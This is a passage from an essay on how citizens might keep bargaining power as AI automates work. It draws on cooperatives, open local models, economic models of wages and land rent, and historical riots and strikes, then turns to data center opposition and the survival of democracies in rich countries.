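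Cooperatives would be more independent. Rural Americans built electric cooperatives with federal loans from the 1930s on, after private utilities left most farms without power. About 900 of them now serve some 42 million people, and each member gets one vote however much electricity they buy. These cooperatives are a good precedent for sharing expensive equipment. But in many of them fewer than one member in ten votes for the board, and members who don't vote might not join a shutdown either.

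People could also keep the machines at home. If Sanders's fund paid out $350 billion a year, one year's payout would buy each American household a machine costing about $2,700. Police would struggle to seize machines from 130 million households, but organizers would have as much trouble getting those households to switch them off together. The machines would also need replacing every few years, so whoever controlled the chip supply could wait until owners needed new ones. A large cooperative data center would be more efficient and easier for members to shut down, but police could quickly occupy it. Members could set its machines to stop working without their keys, but a government could jail the keyholders.

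Building shared compute would take years, and citizens can demand it most effectively while employers and governments still need their work. A cooperative that ran a tenth of a country's compute would have some bargaining power. But the government would also have a strong reason to seize the compute, and the members would then need judges to rule against the seizure and officials to obey the ruling.

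## Self-provision and exit with open models

People who own no part of a data center might still provide some of what they need themselves. A family that grows vegetables practices self-provision, and so does a village that runs its own school. Small groups have usually had to buy expert advice and office work from outside, but open models could let them produce both themselves.

### What a household or town can make

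By October 2026 a household could run a useful model on its own machine. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, describes new computers with 128 gigabytes of memory, some costing up to $6,000. He says open models such as Qwen 3.8 are worse than the best cloud models but fairly close on everyday tasks, from coding to managing a calendar. Newer software also lets these models operate a computer rather than only chat.

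The machine may not save its owner money. At $6,000, it costs as much as 30 months of a subscription at $200 a month, or 25 years of one at $20 a month, not counting electricity. Its owner mainly gets privacy and a service that nobody can cancel.

A household could use an open model to write its own software, get a first opinion on a lease or a blood test, and teach a child algebra at her own pace. A town could share one to draft bylaws, keep accounts and apply for grants, which small towns often hire consultants to do. But lawyers and doctors provide more than advice. If a model suggests an antibiotic for an infection, the patient usually still needs a licensed person to prescribe it and a pharmacy that has it in stock.

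Capable robots could also do physical work, such as growing food, fixing roofs and caring for the old. Models are getting better at some of the reasoning this takes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, scores on a test about photos of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind closed ones. The test involved no robots, so it shows little about whether a machine could build the furniture. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. If that continues, households will soon have much better advice than they can get at home now.

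### What a model does not supply

Housing, transport and food took up about 63 percent of the average American household's spending in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Health care and education took up about 10 percent. An open model by itself helps mostly with these two. Robots could build a house or tend a field, but the household would still need the land.

A town providing for itself would also need energy to run the robots, materials such as steel, fertilizer and medicines, and replacement chips, which no town can make. A household that already owns land, solar panels and tools can therefore do far more with an open model than one that rents an apartment. A model can advise either household on locks or explain an eviction notice, but it can't stop a burglar or a police officer at the door.

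### The parallel-economy argument

Suppose AI takes every job in a town. The baker can still bake, the roofer can still fix roofs, and each still wants the other's work. If there are no jobs for them in the automated economy, they could work for each other and live about as well as before. On this view, exclusion from the automated economy can't make people much poorer, because they can always go back to the economy they had.

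The economist Pascual Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since 2025, turns this intuition into a proof in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and compute keeps growing. He assumes that competitive markets already maximize output. He then imagines moving a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, to a zone where they produce things the old way, without advanced AI.

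Suppose 1,000 people who each produced $50,000 a year before AI move to the zone and produce $50 million a year there. The rest of the economy loses what their work was adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they had been earning $40,000 each, that loss would be $40 million, and total output would rise by $10 million. This contradicts the assumption that markets had already found the arrangement with the highest output, so under that assumption the average wage after AI can't be less than $50,000.

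The proof covers total wages, so workers in some trades may still lose badly. It also doesn't show that workers keep their leverage. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls toward zero as compute grows, even though wages stay positive. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after such AI arrives "we would not be missed."

One weakness of Restrepo's formula is that it lets 1,000 people produce their proportional share of everything the old economy made, including antibiotics and microchips, which a real town of that size couldn't do. Open models might narrow this gap by giving small groups expertise that only large ones used to have, but a small group would need more than expertise to build a chip factory.

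The more serious problem is that the proof treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to compete for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, because people own those inputs too. But the baker and roofer may both be tenants, and combined income could rise while a tenant's wages fell, if her landlord's rents rose by more.

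### Bidding for electricity and land

Economists make a similar case with comparative advantage, the principle that everyone has something worth doing even if someone else does everything better. In an example from Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an hour of compute can produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor would produce only $200 in that hour, but it still makes sense for her to see patients because that frees the compute for engineering.

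This works because she doesn't use compute, but she does use energy and land, and so do data centers. Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter, points to horses, which could still pull things after cars arrived. But they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and their owners found more profitable uses for the land and labor.

This could happen to a household through the price of electricity. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,800 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A family that lost its jobs to AI might earn $15,000 a year by trading with its neighbors, while a nearby data center rents out chips for $4 an hour each. Each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, and everything except electricity costs $2.50 an hour per chip. That leaves $1.50 for 1.5 kilowatt-hours, so the data center can pay up to $1 per kilowatt-hour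 without losing money.

If scarcity pushes the price of power to $1, the family's bill rises to $10,500, or 70 percent of its income. The family may need the power much more than the data center's customers do, but it can't bid more money than it has. Running an open model at home doesn't change this much, because the data center can run the same model, probably with less electricity per task.

If the family owned enough solar panels to meet its needs, the higher price would not hurt it, and it could sell any spare power for $1. Owning the inputs they use may therefore protect people from competition with machines more than their skills do.

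Electricity probably wouldn't cost $1 for long if companies were free to build more power plants, since new plants can usually make it for much less. Land is harder to add. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for total output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor (including AI workers), K is capital and W is land, which stays fixed. Suppose c is 0.1, so landowners get a tenth of all income. Suppose also that labor and capital both grow a thousandfold because AI workers and machines multiply. Output rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power of 0.9, or about 500. Since there are 1,000 times as many workers but only about 500 times as much output, the wage halves. The rent on an acre rises about 500-fold, because the amount of land hasn't changed.

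An hour's pay would then rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology would not fix this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. It could give people more manufactured goods while land for a house or a farm became unaffordable. That would especially hurt people who wanted to provide for themselves.

The formula is crude. If AI found ways to grow food on much less land, for example, rents might rise less. But Korinek and Suh also conclude in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that scarce inputs nobody can reproduce may make a fall in wages worse. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. He means only wages, since people might live on dividends or welfare instead.

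Smith is more optimistic, partly because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so factories may limit the growth of AI before energy does. He also thinks most governments would stop AI from taking the energy people need to live, and he favors laws limiting data centers' use of land and energy. His historical examples are less reassuring. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of Indians in the late 1800s. In both cases, a government could have protected the people who lost out.

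### When leaving gives power

If people could provide for themselves, they could also leave an employer, a company or a state that treated them badly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied when leaving gives people power. He distinguished exit, which means leaving, from voice, which means staying and pressing for change. Exit works well against a business because the business loses money when customers leave.

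Exit works less well with public schools, an example from Hirschman that Lowenstein (2025) describes. Public schools don't depend on profit, so they respond less to complaints, and when wealthier parents move their children to private schools, the public schools also lose some of their most influential critics. Self-provision could have the same effect, because the families who can afford land, panels and a $6,000 computer are often the ones best placed to demand better public services, and they may stop caring about services they no longer use.

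Open models do make exit more effective against AI companies. If a million households canceled $20 monthly subscriptions, the companies would lose $240 million a year. That is less than 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026, but a company that wants to grow would notice the loss, and would notice ten million cancellations much more.

Exit has more complicated effects on states. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, noted that when people leave a small band after a quarrel, those who remain may think "good riddance." European governments mostly allowed the huge emigration of the nineteenth century because it relieved them of surplus workers and potential revolutionaries. A study of Italy before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Many of the countries people left also extended the vote in this period,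 and Hirschman suggested that this may have been safer for their rulers because so many discontented people had gone. Exit may therefore sometimes help those who stay.

Governments hurt by exit may make concessions or use force, as landlords did when they were losing serfs. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every thousand Irish people left each year, mostly for Britain, and politicians began to fear that the country was dying. In 1958 they adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman thought a weaker British economy might partly explain this. East Germany was also losing people it needed, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in.

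If AI replaces workers, governments could lose less money when citizens leave, or even save money. Suppose a government collects $15,000 a year in taxes from a worker and spends $10,000 on services for her. It loses $5,000 a year if she leaves. If AI takes her job and her taxes fall to $1,000, it saves $9,000 a year when she leaves. It then has no financial reason to stop her from leaving or to improve her life so that she stays. It also saves money if she stays in the country but provides for herself instead of using public services.

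### Living beyond the reach of states

For many centuries, large numbers of people in Southeast Asia lived without a state. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott studied the highlands that run from northeastern India through southern China to Vietnam. This region, which he calls Zomia, covers about 2.5 million square kilometers, and its minority peoples number roughly 80 to 100 million. Scott argues that many of their ancestors had fled taxes, forced labor and conscription in the valleys. The evidence for this is good from the fourteenth century on but more ambiguous before that.

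The hill peoples chose ways of living that made them hard to rule. They farmed scattered plots and moved often, so tax collectors had little to count or seize. They kept trading with the valleys but could refuse terms they didn't like. This self-provision on a very large scale protected them for a long time.

Flight to the hills also put some pressure on valley rulers, who had plenty of land but few people. In Scott's words, "the more a state pressed its subjects, the fewer subjects it had." But this pressure existed because the rulers needed workers and soldiers, so a state that didn't need people wouldn't face it. It also gave the hill peoples no say in how the valley states behaved, and those states often responded by raiding for slaves.

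The hills stopped being a refuge when states could reach them and wanted what was there. Roads, railways, aircraft and modern weapons removed the advantage of steep terrain. Governments also found oil, copper, timber and good sites for hydroelectric dams on land they had considered useless. They moved in settlers from the plains and made mobile farmers live in permanent villages. Scott considers the change so complete that he doesn't apply his argument to the region after about 1950.

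Governments once came to the hills to capture people, but later they came mainly for land and resources. That is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to live quietly beside an automated economy. A town whose people nobody needs might be left alone if nobody wants its land. If it has cheap power, water or room for a data center, it will stay independent only as long as something stops a stronger buyer or government from taking them.

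Self-provision can raise the minimum a person can fall to, but only by as much as she can make with inputs that others can't outbid her for or take away. It may also make her easier to ignore, because an employer or government loses less when she withdraws, as in the bargaining example, and she causes it less trouble when it neglects her.

### A minimum that works like a strike fund

The best reply is that people who can live without a wage can hold out longer for a better one. Unions keep strike funds for this reason. When the United Auto Workers struck against three American carmakers in 2023, its fund held about $825 million and paid strikers $500 a week. If all of its roughly 146,000 members at those companies had walked out at once, the money would have lasted about 11 weeks. The union instead struck a few plants first and then added more. After about six weeks it won raises of 25 percent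 over the life of the contract.

If those workers had grown much of their food and made their own electricity, so that each could manage on $250 a week, the same fund could have supported all of them for more than 22 weeks. The carmakers would have known this and might have made a better offer sooner.

West Indian sugar planters also wanted workers off their small plots, because workers who grew their own food had leverage. But they had that leverage only because the planters still needed someone to cut the cane.

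A secure minimum helps people bargain if the other side is losing something while it waits. A carmaker with idle factories loses money every week, so it matters whether strikers can last 11 weeks or 22. If its factories ran without workers, it could wait indefinitely. The minimum also has to be out of the opponent's control, since strikers who rent their homes from their employer can't hold out for long once it evicts them. And the strikers have to want their jobs back. If they are comfortable enough at home to give up the job, the employer faces individual resignations instead of a strike.

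All of this favors building up self-provision soon, while most employers still need workers. It would keep some value later, because a government that pays most people's income can threaten to cut off anyone who opposes it, and someone who can feed and house herself has less reason to give in. But if the government no longer needed her work, she would need some other way to get its attention.

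## Disruption as the leverage that remains

People whose work nobody needs can still block the road to a data center, refuse it a permit or cut off its power. Disruption like this stops the work of other people or machines, so it can cost an owner far more than the disrupters ever contributed, whereas a strike can cost an employer only what the strikers' own work was adding.

In the bargaining example, an owner whose machines could make only 50 without the workforce lost 25 if the workers withdrew. When the machines could make 95 alone, the owner lost only 2.5. Protesters who kept a tenth of the machines idle for a year would reduce what the machines made by 5 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Automation therefore weakens strikes but gives disrupters more to block. It also gives the owner more money to spend on guards.

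### People without jobs

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied four American protest movements, including one of unemployed workers, and argued that poor people win concessions mainly by defying the rules on which institutions depend. Factory workers can do this by striking, but the unemployed have no jobs to leave, so they can only disrupt public order. In August 1931, for example, Chicago police killed three people in a crowd resisting an eviction, and the mayor then temporarily suspended evictions.

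Officials can ignore disrupters, punish them or try to satisfy them. Piven and Cloward thought the choice depended on how much the disrupted institution mattered to powerful people, and on how secure politicians felt about the next election.

The gains often didn't last. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Piven and Cloward argued that governments expand relief when poor people cause disorder and cut it once order returns. The number of families on the main federal welfare program roughly doubled in the 1960s, a decade of urban riots, though court rulings that let more people apply also contributed. Congress abolished the program in 1996.

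### What makes a threat useful

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) why the power to hurt someone is not enough to win concessions. The other side has to believe both that the threat is real and that giving in will prevent the harm. If a robber is going to shoot whatever his victim does, the victim has no reason to hand over the money. A useful threat is therefore credible and conditional, and someone has to be able to call it off.

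Scattered saboteurs can easily be credible, because they are already doing damage, but they usually fail the other two tests. In December 2022, someone fired on two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for days. Nobody publicly made a demand, so officials had nothing to concede.

Even saboteurs with a clear demand may be unable to stop each other, which gives a ruler less reason to concede. Suppose their attacks cost him $5 million a year and the concession they want would cost him $3 million a year. If one organization can end all the attacks, he gains $2 million a year by conceding. If the attackers act independently and only a fifth of them would stop, conceding would prevent $1 million in damage a year, less than the concession costs. He would do better to spend $2 million a year on police who prevent half of the attacks,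 since that would avoid $2.5 million in damage.

Saboteurs also have a harder time bargaining than unions do. A union has an office, and its leaders can sign a contract. Saboteurs survive by hiding, but a government can't bargain with people it can't find, and it can arrest them if they come forward.

Piven and Cloward were suspicious of formal organizations, which they thought drew poor people off the streets and into meetings. Schelling's tests suggest that disrupters need organizations anyway, because even if disorder gets a government's attention, someone has to be able to offer to end it.

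### Riots before the Reform Act

The Swing riots in England seem to contradict this. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm laborers burned haystacks, broke threshing machines and sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Nobody seems to have coordinated the riots, and they had no clear political program. Yet they probably helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote to more property owners and gave growing industrial cities seats in Parliament.

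*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) maps 2,818 of these riots and counts how many occurred within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. It compares these counts with the results of the 1831 election, which was effectively a referendum on reform. Pro-reform parties won an average of 56.6 percent of a constituency's seats, up from 42.9 percent in 1830. After accounting for earlier results, patronage, occupations and other local conditions, the paper finds that each additional riot nearby raised this share by 0.47 percentage points.

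Aidt and Franck write that the riots explain about half of the rise between the two elections. That looks slightly high for this estimate, since the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot those would account for about 4.5 points, a third of the rise. But the effect was larger, at 11 to 16 points, when Aidt and Franck matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none.

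Two checks make it more likely that the riots caused the change. Places that later had riots were not noticeably more favorable to reform in the 1830 election. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters were reacting to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbors.

The rioters were not among those voters, because farm laborers could not vote before or after the Act. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote before it, and 4 to 6 percent could afterward. Troops put down the riots, and the authorities hanged 19 people and shipped about 480 to Australia. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have seen a limited reform as a way to separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If so, fear of the laborers led to a bargain with other people, who had more to offer in return.

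A later stage of the reform passed Schelling's tests more easily. In May 1832, after the House of Lords blocked the bill, the prime minister resigned and riots broke out in industrial towns. Middle-class political organizations with one specific demand appear to have supported the riots. The king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and it became law in June.

The laborers did win something for themselves. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farm labor was so cheap that the machines saved farmers little, and a moderate risk of arson deterred many of them. The owner of an automated factory would lose much more by giving up his machines, so would have a much stronger reason to guard them.

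### Riots in Africa

Riots have also won concessions from modern autocrats. *The Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Aidt and Leon, 2014) studies 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. It uses droughts, which governments don't control, to isolate the effect of riots, because riots and political change can each cause the other. By some of its estimates, riots set off by drought raised a country's chance of democratic change from 5.7 percent to about 22 percent.

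Drought might affect politics in other ways, for example by making people poorer. Aidt and Leon partly dealt with this by holding economic growth constant. They also looked separately at transitions in which the government had made concessions, and found the same link with riots.

Their main example shows that a ruler can make concessions and still keep power. After months of strikes and riots in Togo, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma legalized opposition parties in April 1991 and later agreed to a national conference and a presidential election. The opposition expected fraud and boycotted the election, which he won with 96 percent of the vote. He remained president until he died in 2005.

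Aidt and Leon think riots work partly as a signal. A government can't be sure how close it is to a revolution, so it can treat a riot as a sign that the danger may be growing. A government with automated police and good surveillance would know much more about the danger, and would probably have less to fear.

### Governments that answered with force

The Luddites, whose machine-breaking Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot," came closer than most saboteurs to making a useful threat. From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands broke the knitting frames of employers who paid less than the customary rates and often spared the frames of those who paid properly. An employer could therefore protect his machines by raising wages, and some did for a while.

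The government defeated the Luddites by force, even though they had a clear demand, could aim their attacks, and most of them still had skills that employers needed. It stationed about 12,000 troops in the affected areas, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

More recent movements have needed soldiers or police to change sides. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, a little over half of them nonviolent. Large nonviolent campaigns tend to win because many kinds of people join, which makes security forces more likely to refuse orders, as they did in Serbia in 2000, and business leaders and other allies more likely to abandon the government.

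Nonviolent campaigns now fail more often. In the 1990s, 65 percent succeeded, compared with fewer than 34 percent since 2010. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded over the same period. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. This isn't directly comparable with the 34 percent figure, because a movement can bring down a ruler without achieving democracy.

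Chenoweth mostly attributes the decline to changes in the movements. The average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent after 2010. Organizers have relied on demonstrations, which they can arrange quickly online, and have neglected general strikes, which hurt the economy more and can win concessions faster. Governments can also watch organizers more easily when they work online.

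This is discouraging for people AI has replaced, because they could still demonstrate but could not strike. An open model that runs on a home computer might help organizers keep their plans private, but it would not make a demonstration more disruptive for the government.

The evidence on peaceful protest is weaker than its reputation. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reexamined Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's influential book and found misreported results and conclusions that changed under reasonable alternative assumptions. They argue that the data give no clear reason to think nonviolence works much better than violence, though they don't claim that it backfires. Their criticism is of that comparison, so it doesn't explain away the recent decline.

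### The revolt condition with automated police

The revolt condition from the discussion of rifles, p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ, also shows how citizens could have more reason to revolt and less ability to threaten it. Suppose that, in the earlier musket example, automation raises the elite's share to 90 percent while automated police reduce the chance of success to one in ten:

| | Muskets | Automated police |
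|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of income (θ) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Output destroyed (μ) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| What citizens can expect from revolting | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| What they have now | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| What they would gain from a successful revolt | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Citizens would now gain twice as much from success, but trying would leave them worse off, because 0.07 is less than 0.10. The elite therefore do not need to concede anything.

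The elite still can't take everything. If it left citizens less than 7 percent, the threat would become credible again. In a very rich economy, 7 percent could be enough for everyone to live well. But if better police reduced the chance of success to one in a hundred, the elite would have to leave citizens only 0.7 percent.

Citizens' threat can matter even when their odds are poor. If the elite takes 90 percent, a chance of about one in seven would be enough, compared with four in seven if it takes 60 percent. Whether p is closer to 5 percent or 20 percent could therefore determine whether citizens have any leverage.

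A failed revolt can also do a lot of damage, and an elite might make concessions to avoid one. But citizens who would end up worse off have little reason to go through with it, unless they are angry enough not to care. The elite may therefore decide to risk a revolt rather than make concessions.

### Whether robots could hold a country

A 2026 dispute about military robots is largely about how low p could go. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that governments may no longer need popular support to produce weapons, that robots may obey orders human soldiers would refuse, and that finding and killing dissenters may become cheap. It predicts that governments could then ignore mass protests fairly easily, although individual hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems.

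A commenter objected that winning a war is easier than holding territory afterward. The commenter argued that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace nearly everyone nearby. Insurgents could keep him from using most of what he had captured, so he would still need people to accept his government.

The reply was that a ruler needs this acceptance mainly because people run the economy. If robots do the work, they only have to protect the mines and factories that supply more robots. Another participant noticed that the two sides agreed about how the conflict would work but disagreed about whether the ruler would kill on that scale, and said this "looks like a crux parameter."

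Rulers who kill large numbers of their own people also risk a reaction from other countries, and some rulers have scruples. These restraints would remain after full automation ended rulers' need for workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, so a population's safety would depend much more on its ruler's character and on how other countries would react.

A ruler also has options that fall between mass murder and winning people over. In the early 1950s, British authorities fighting communist guerrillas in Malaya moved about half a million rural people into guarded villages, which cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits. The insurgency failed, though Britain's promise of independence for Malaya also helped defeat it. Robots that could guard, search and watch people cheaply would make this kind of control easier, even for a ruler who did not want to kill many people.

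The skeptical commenter also estimated that governments lose between 5 and 20 percent of the conflicts that begin when they shoot protesters, and thought this was enough to make governments prefer concessions. The estimate has no source, and its range includes the one-in-seven threshold. Citizens in the example could expect 0.14 from revolting if their chance of success were 20 percent, which is more than the 0.10 they have, but only 0.035 if it were 5 percent.

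Other participants argued from recent wars. One pointed out that an attacker can cripple a country's armed forces from the air without occupying it, which is true but doesn't help a ruler who has to govern the country. Another observed that drones in Ukraine fight alongside infantry and haven't replaced it, which is a good reason to doubt that robots can hold a hostile country now. The case for doubt gets weaker if robots improve and the ruler stops needing anything from the people who live there.

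### AI-aided cyberattacks

Hacking looks more like the rifle than most other forms of disruption do, because a small group with a capable open model might threaten systems that millions of people use. Banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices depend on software. Attackers would not need a crowd or an economic role.

An organization attacked with an open model can use the same model to defend itself. A large company can use it to look for weaknesses in its own software, run far more copies than the attackers can, and often get a better closed model months before an equally good open one appears. The company also knows its own systems and can repair them. But an attacker may need only one weakness that the defenders missed, and many hospitals and small towns use old software that they can't easily replace.

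One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* expected individual hackers to be powerless against defenses run by superintelligent AI. Another suggested that defenders might have the advantage, so that hacking would mainly threaten civilian infrastructure and not the military. Hackers could then hurt hospital patients and people waiting for their wages much more easily than they could hurt the ruler.

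Attacks like these would probably turn the public against the attackers. They would also give a government a popular reason to search computers, monitor AI use and restrict open models. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but a government can ban new releases, punish possession and press hosting companies to remove the models. Everyone else who relied on open models would then lose some of their protection.

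### Blocking data centers

The most successful disruption of AI so far has been lawful. A data center needs land, electricity, water and usually a local permit, so residents can stop it before construction starts. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

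TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that in the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period. The tracking group had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. It belongs to an AI intelligence company and sells its full reports, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the conflict.

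A delayed project may still be built, so counting cancellations is a stricter test. The climate company Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion.

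States and voters have also moved to restrict data centers. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and that New York imposed a one-year moratorium in July, which industry supporters feared other Democrats would imitate. In November, 41 measures to restrict or ban data centers were on ballots in eight states (Merino, 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*). Voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

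This opposition can pass all of Schelling's tests. A town council can refuse a permit without losing much, say what would change its mind, and then grant the permit. The average project blocked or delayed in the second quarter was worth about $1.5 billion. If such a project would earn 10 percent a year, a year's delay would cost its developer $150 million, or $7,500 for each resident of a town of 20,000, so the developer might offer the town a good deal to avoid the delay.

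But the developer can also go elsewhere. If moving to another site would delay the project by only three months, the town's refusal would cost the developer less than $40 million, or about $1,900 per resident. Towns therefore have more leverage when many others refuse too. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Even so, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found in October that the largest cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects.

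Many residents don't want a deal with the developer. If no offer would change their minds, the developer has no reason to make one. The residents get protection from the data center, which may satisfy them, but no share of the income from AI. Threatening to block construction might still be one of the better ways to demand a share.

An open model could help residents read a long permit application, check its claims about water and write objections. Developers can use AI for the same work, but a town's veto doesn't depend on who writes the better documents. The model helps residents because their town can already withhold approval.

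Towns have this leverage mainly while companies are still building. Refusing a permit can't stop a data center that is already running, though its owner may need the town's approval again to get more land or power. If companies eventually have all the sites they need, or can build in countries where people aren't allowed to object, local vetoes will give towns much less leverage.

The veto also depends on higher levels of government. *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026) reports that San Marcos imposed its ban by changing its zoning rules, and that a state senator promised to challenge it. States have overruled towns that blocked housing, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to overrule bans on data centers, because the centers are so unpopular. That reasoning holds only while state politicians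 have to worry about elections and the police obey the courts.

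## Whether votes and law can hold without labor behind them

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that political rights may not depend on being economically needed. A town, for example, can refuse a data center even if none of its residents has a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article about liability for AI agents, makes the objection in a single sentence: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." If that is right, people who can no longer win an income by striking can still use their votes to get one.

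### People who win without working

Pensioners are the most familiar example. Few of them have jobs to leave, yet the OECD's *Old-age pensions* reports that the average member country spent 9.4 percent of GDP on programs for older people and survivors in 2023. That was about 21 percent of all government spending. Older people are also more likely to vote. In Britain's 2024 election, turnout among people aged 65 and over was almost twice that of people under 25, according to the University of Bath.

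Other groups have won rights with even less economic leverage. In 1918 Britain ended its ban on voting by people who received poor relief. In 2018 Spain gave the vote back to about 100,000 disabled people whom courts had excluded, and Germany's constitutional court struck down a similar exclusion in early 2019. None of these people could have stopped the economy, and no government feared they would revolt.

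Votes explain less of the pensioners' success than they seem to. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found that democracy had little effect on the size of pension budgets or how governments divided them. If anything, democracies spent slightly less of their GDP on pensions than nondemocracies with similar economies and populations. An article in *The Political Quarterly* also cautions against assuming that older people share the same views or vote consistently enough to get what they want. Governments must have another reason to pay pensions, at least where citizens cannot vote their leaders out.

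Workers are probably a large part of the answer. A pension is partly delayed pay, and people can fight for it while they can still strike. *The End of Retirement* describes how American unions bargained for pensions, and how many companies without unions matched those pensions to stop their own workers from organizing.

Retirees also rely on workers every day. An article in Policy Options points out that money is useless to them unless somebody provides the food and health care they want to buy. In 2025 OECD countries had about three people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 and over. By 2050 there will be fewer than two, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025).

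All these groups, however, live in states that still depend on other citizens' work. Disabled people have relatives with jobs, and most workers know that they may become disabled themselves. A government that needs most of its people has good reason to look after the rest, but its behavior doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nobody. Machines might supply pensioners with plenty of food and care, but the people who controlled the machines might have no reason to share it.

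### What could decide between the two explanations

That reply is a little too convenient, because anyone can use it to dismiss every example for as long as states need some workers. Anyone who gives it should also make a prediction.

The best test would follow democracies and autocracies as both replace workers with machines. If governments provide benefits because they need workers, both should cut them, even while national income grows. If votes protect people, only autocracies should cut them. The similar pension budgets that Mulligan and colleagues found in democracies and autocracies fit the first explanation slightly better, because both needed workers at the time. But autocrats who fear unrest may keep paying benefits, as Oman's sultan did, so we would learn little from the test if neither kind of government cut them.

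Researchers could run a smaller test now in former mining regions, where people kept their votes after the country stopped needing their coal. If schools and hospitals there declined faster than in equally poor regions with as many votes but busier industries, that would suggest that being needed matters separately from having votes. The test would be incomplete because the national government still relies on workers elsewhere. Norway can't settle the question for the same reason. Researchers may not get a clear answer until most citizens have lost their leverage and are much less able to act on it.

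### Rich democracies rarely fall

Democracies have rarely fallen in rich countries. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, shortly before its military coup. Argentina's income per person was then $8,043, in 2005 prices adjusted for purchasing power, according to Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016).

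Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Debate: Why Democracies Survive*, tested the idea on a century of data, from 1920 to 2019. They estimated how likely an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century was to last another 20 years:

| Income per person | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | a little over one in three |
| $5,000 | 60% |
| $10,000 | 75% |
| $20,000 | 97% |

Even the best of these odds get worse over longer periods. A democracy with a 97 percent chance of surviving each 20-year period has about an 86 percent chance of surviving a century.

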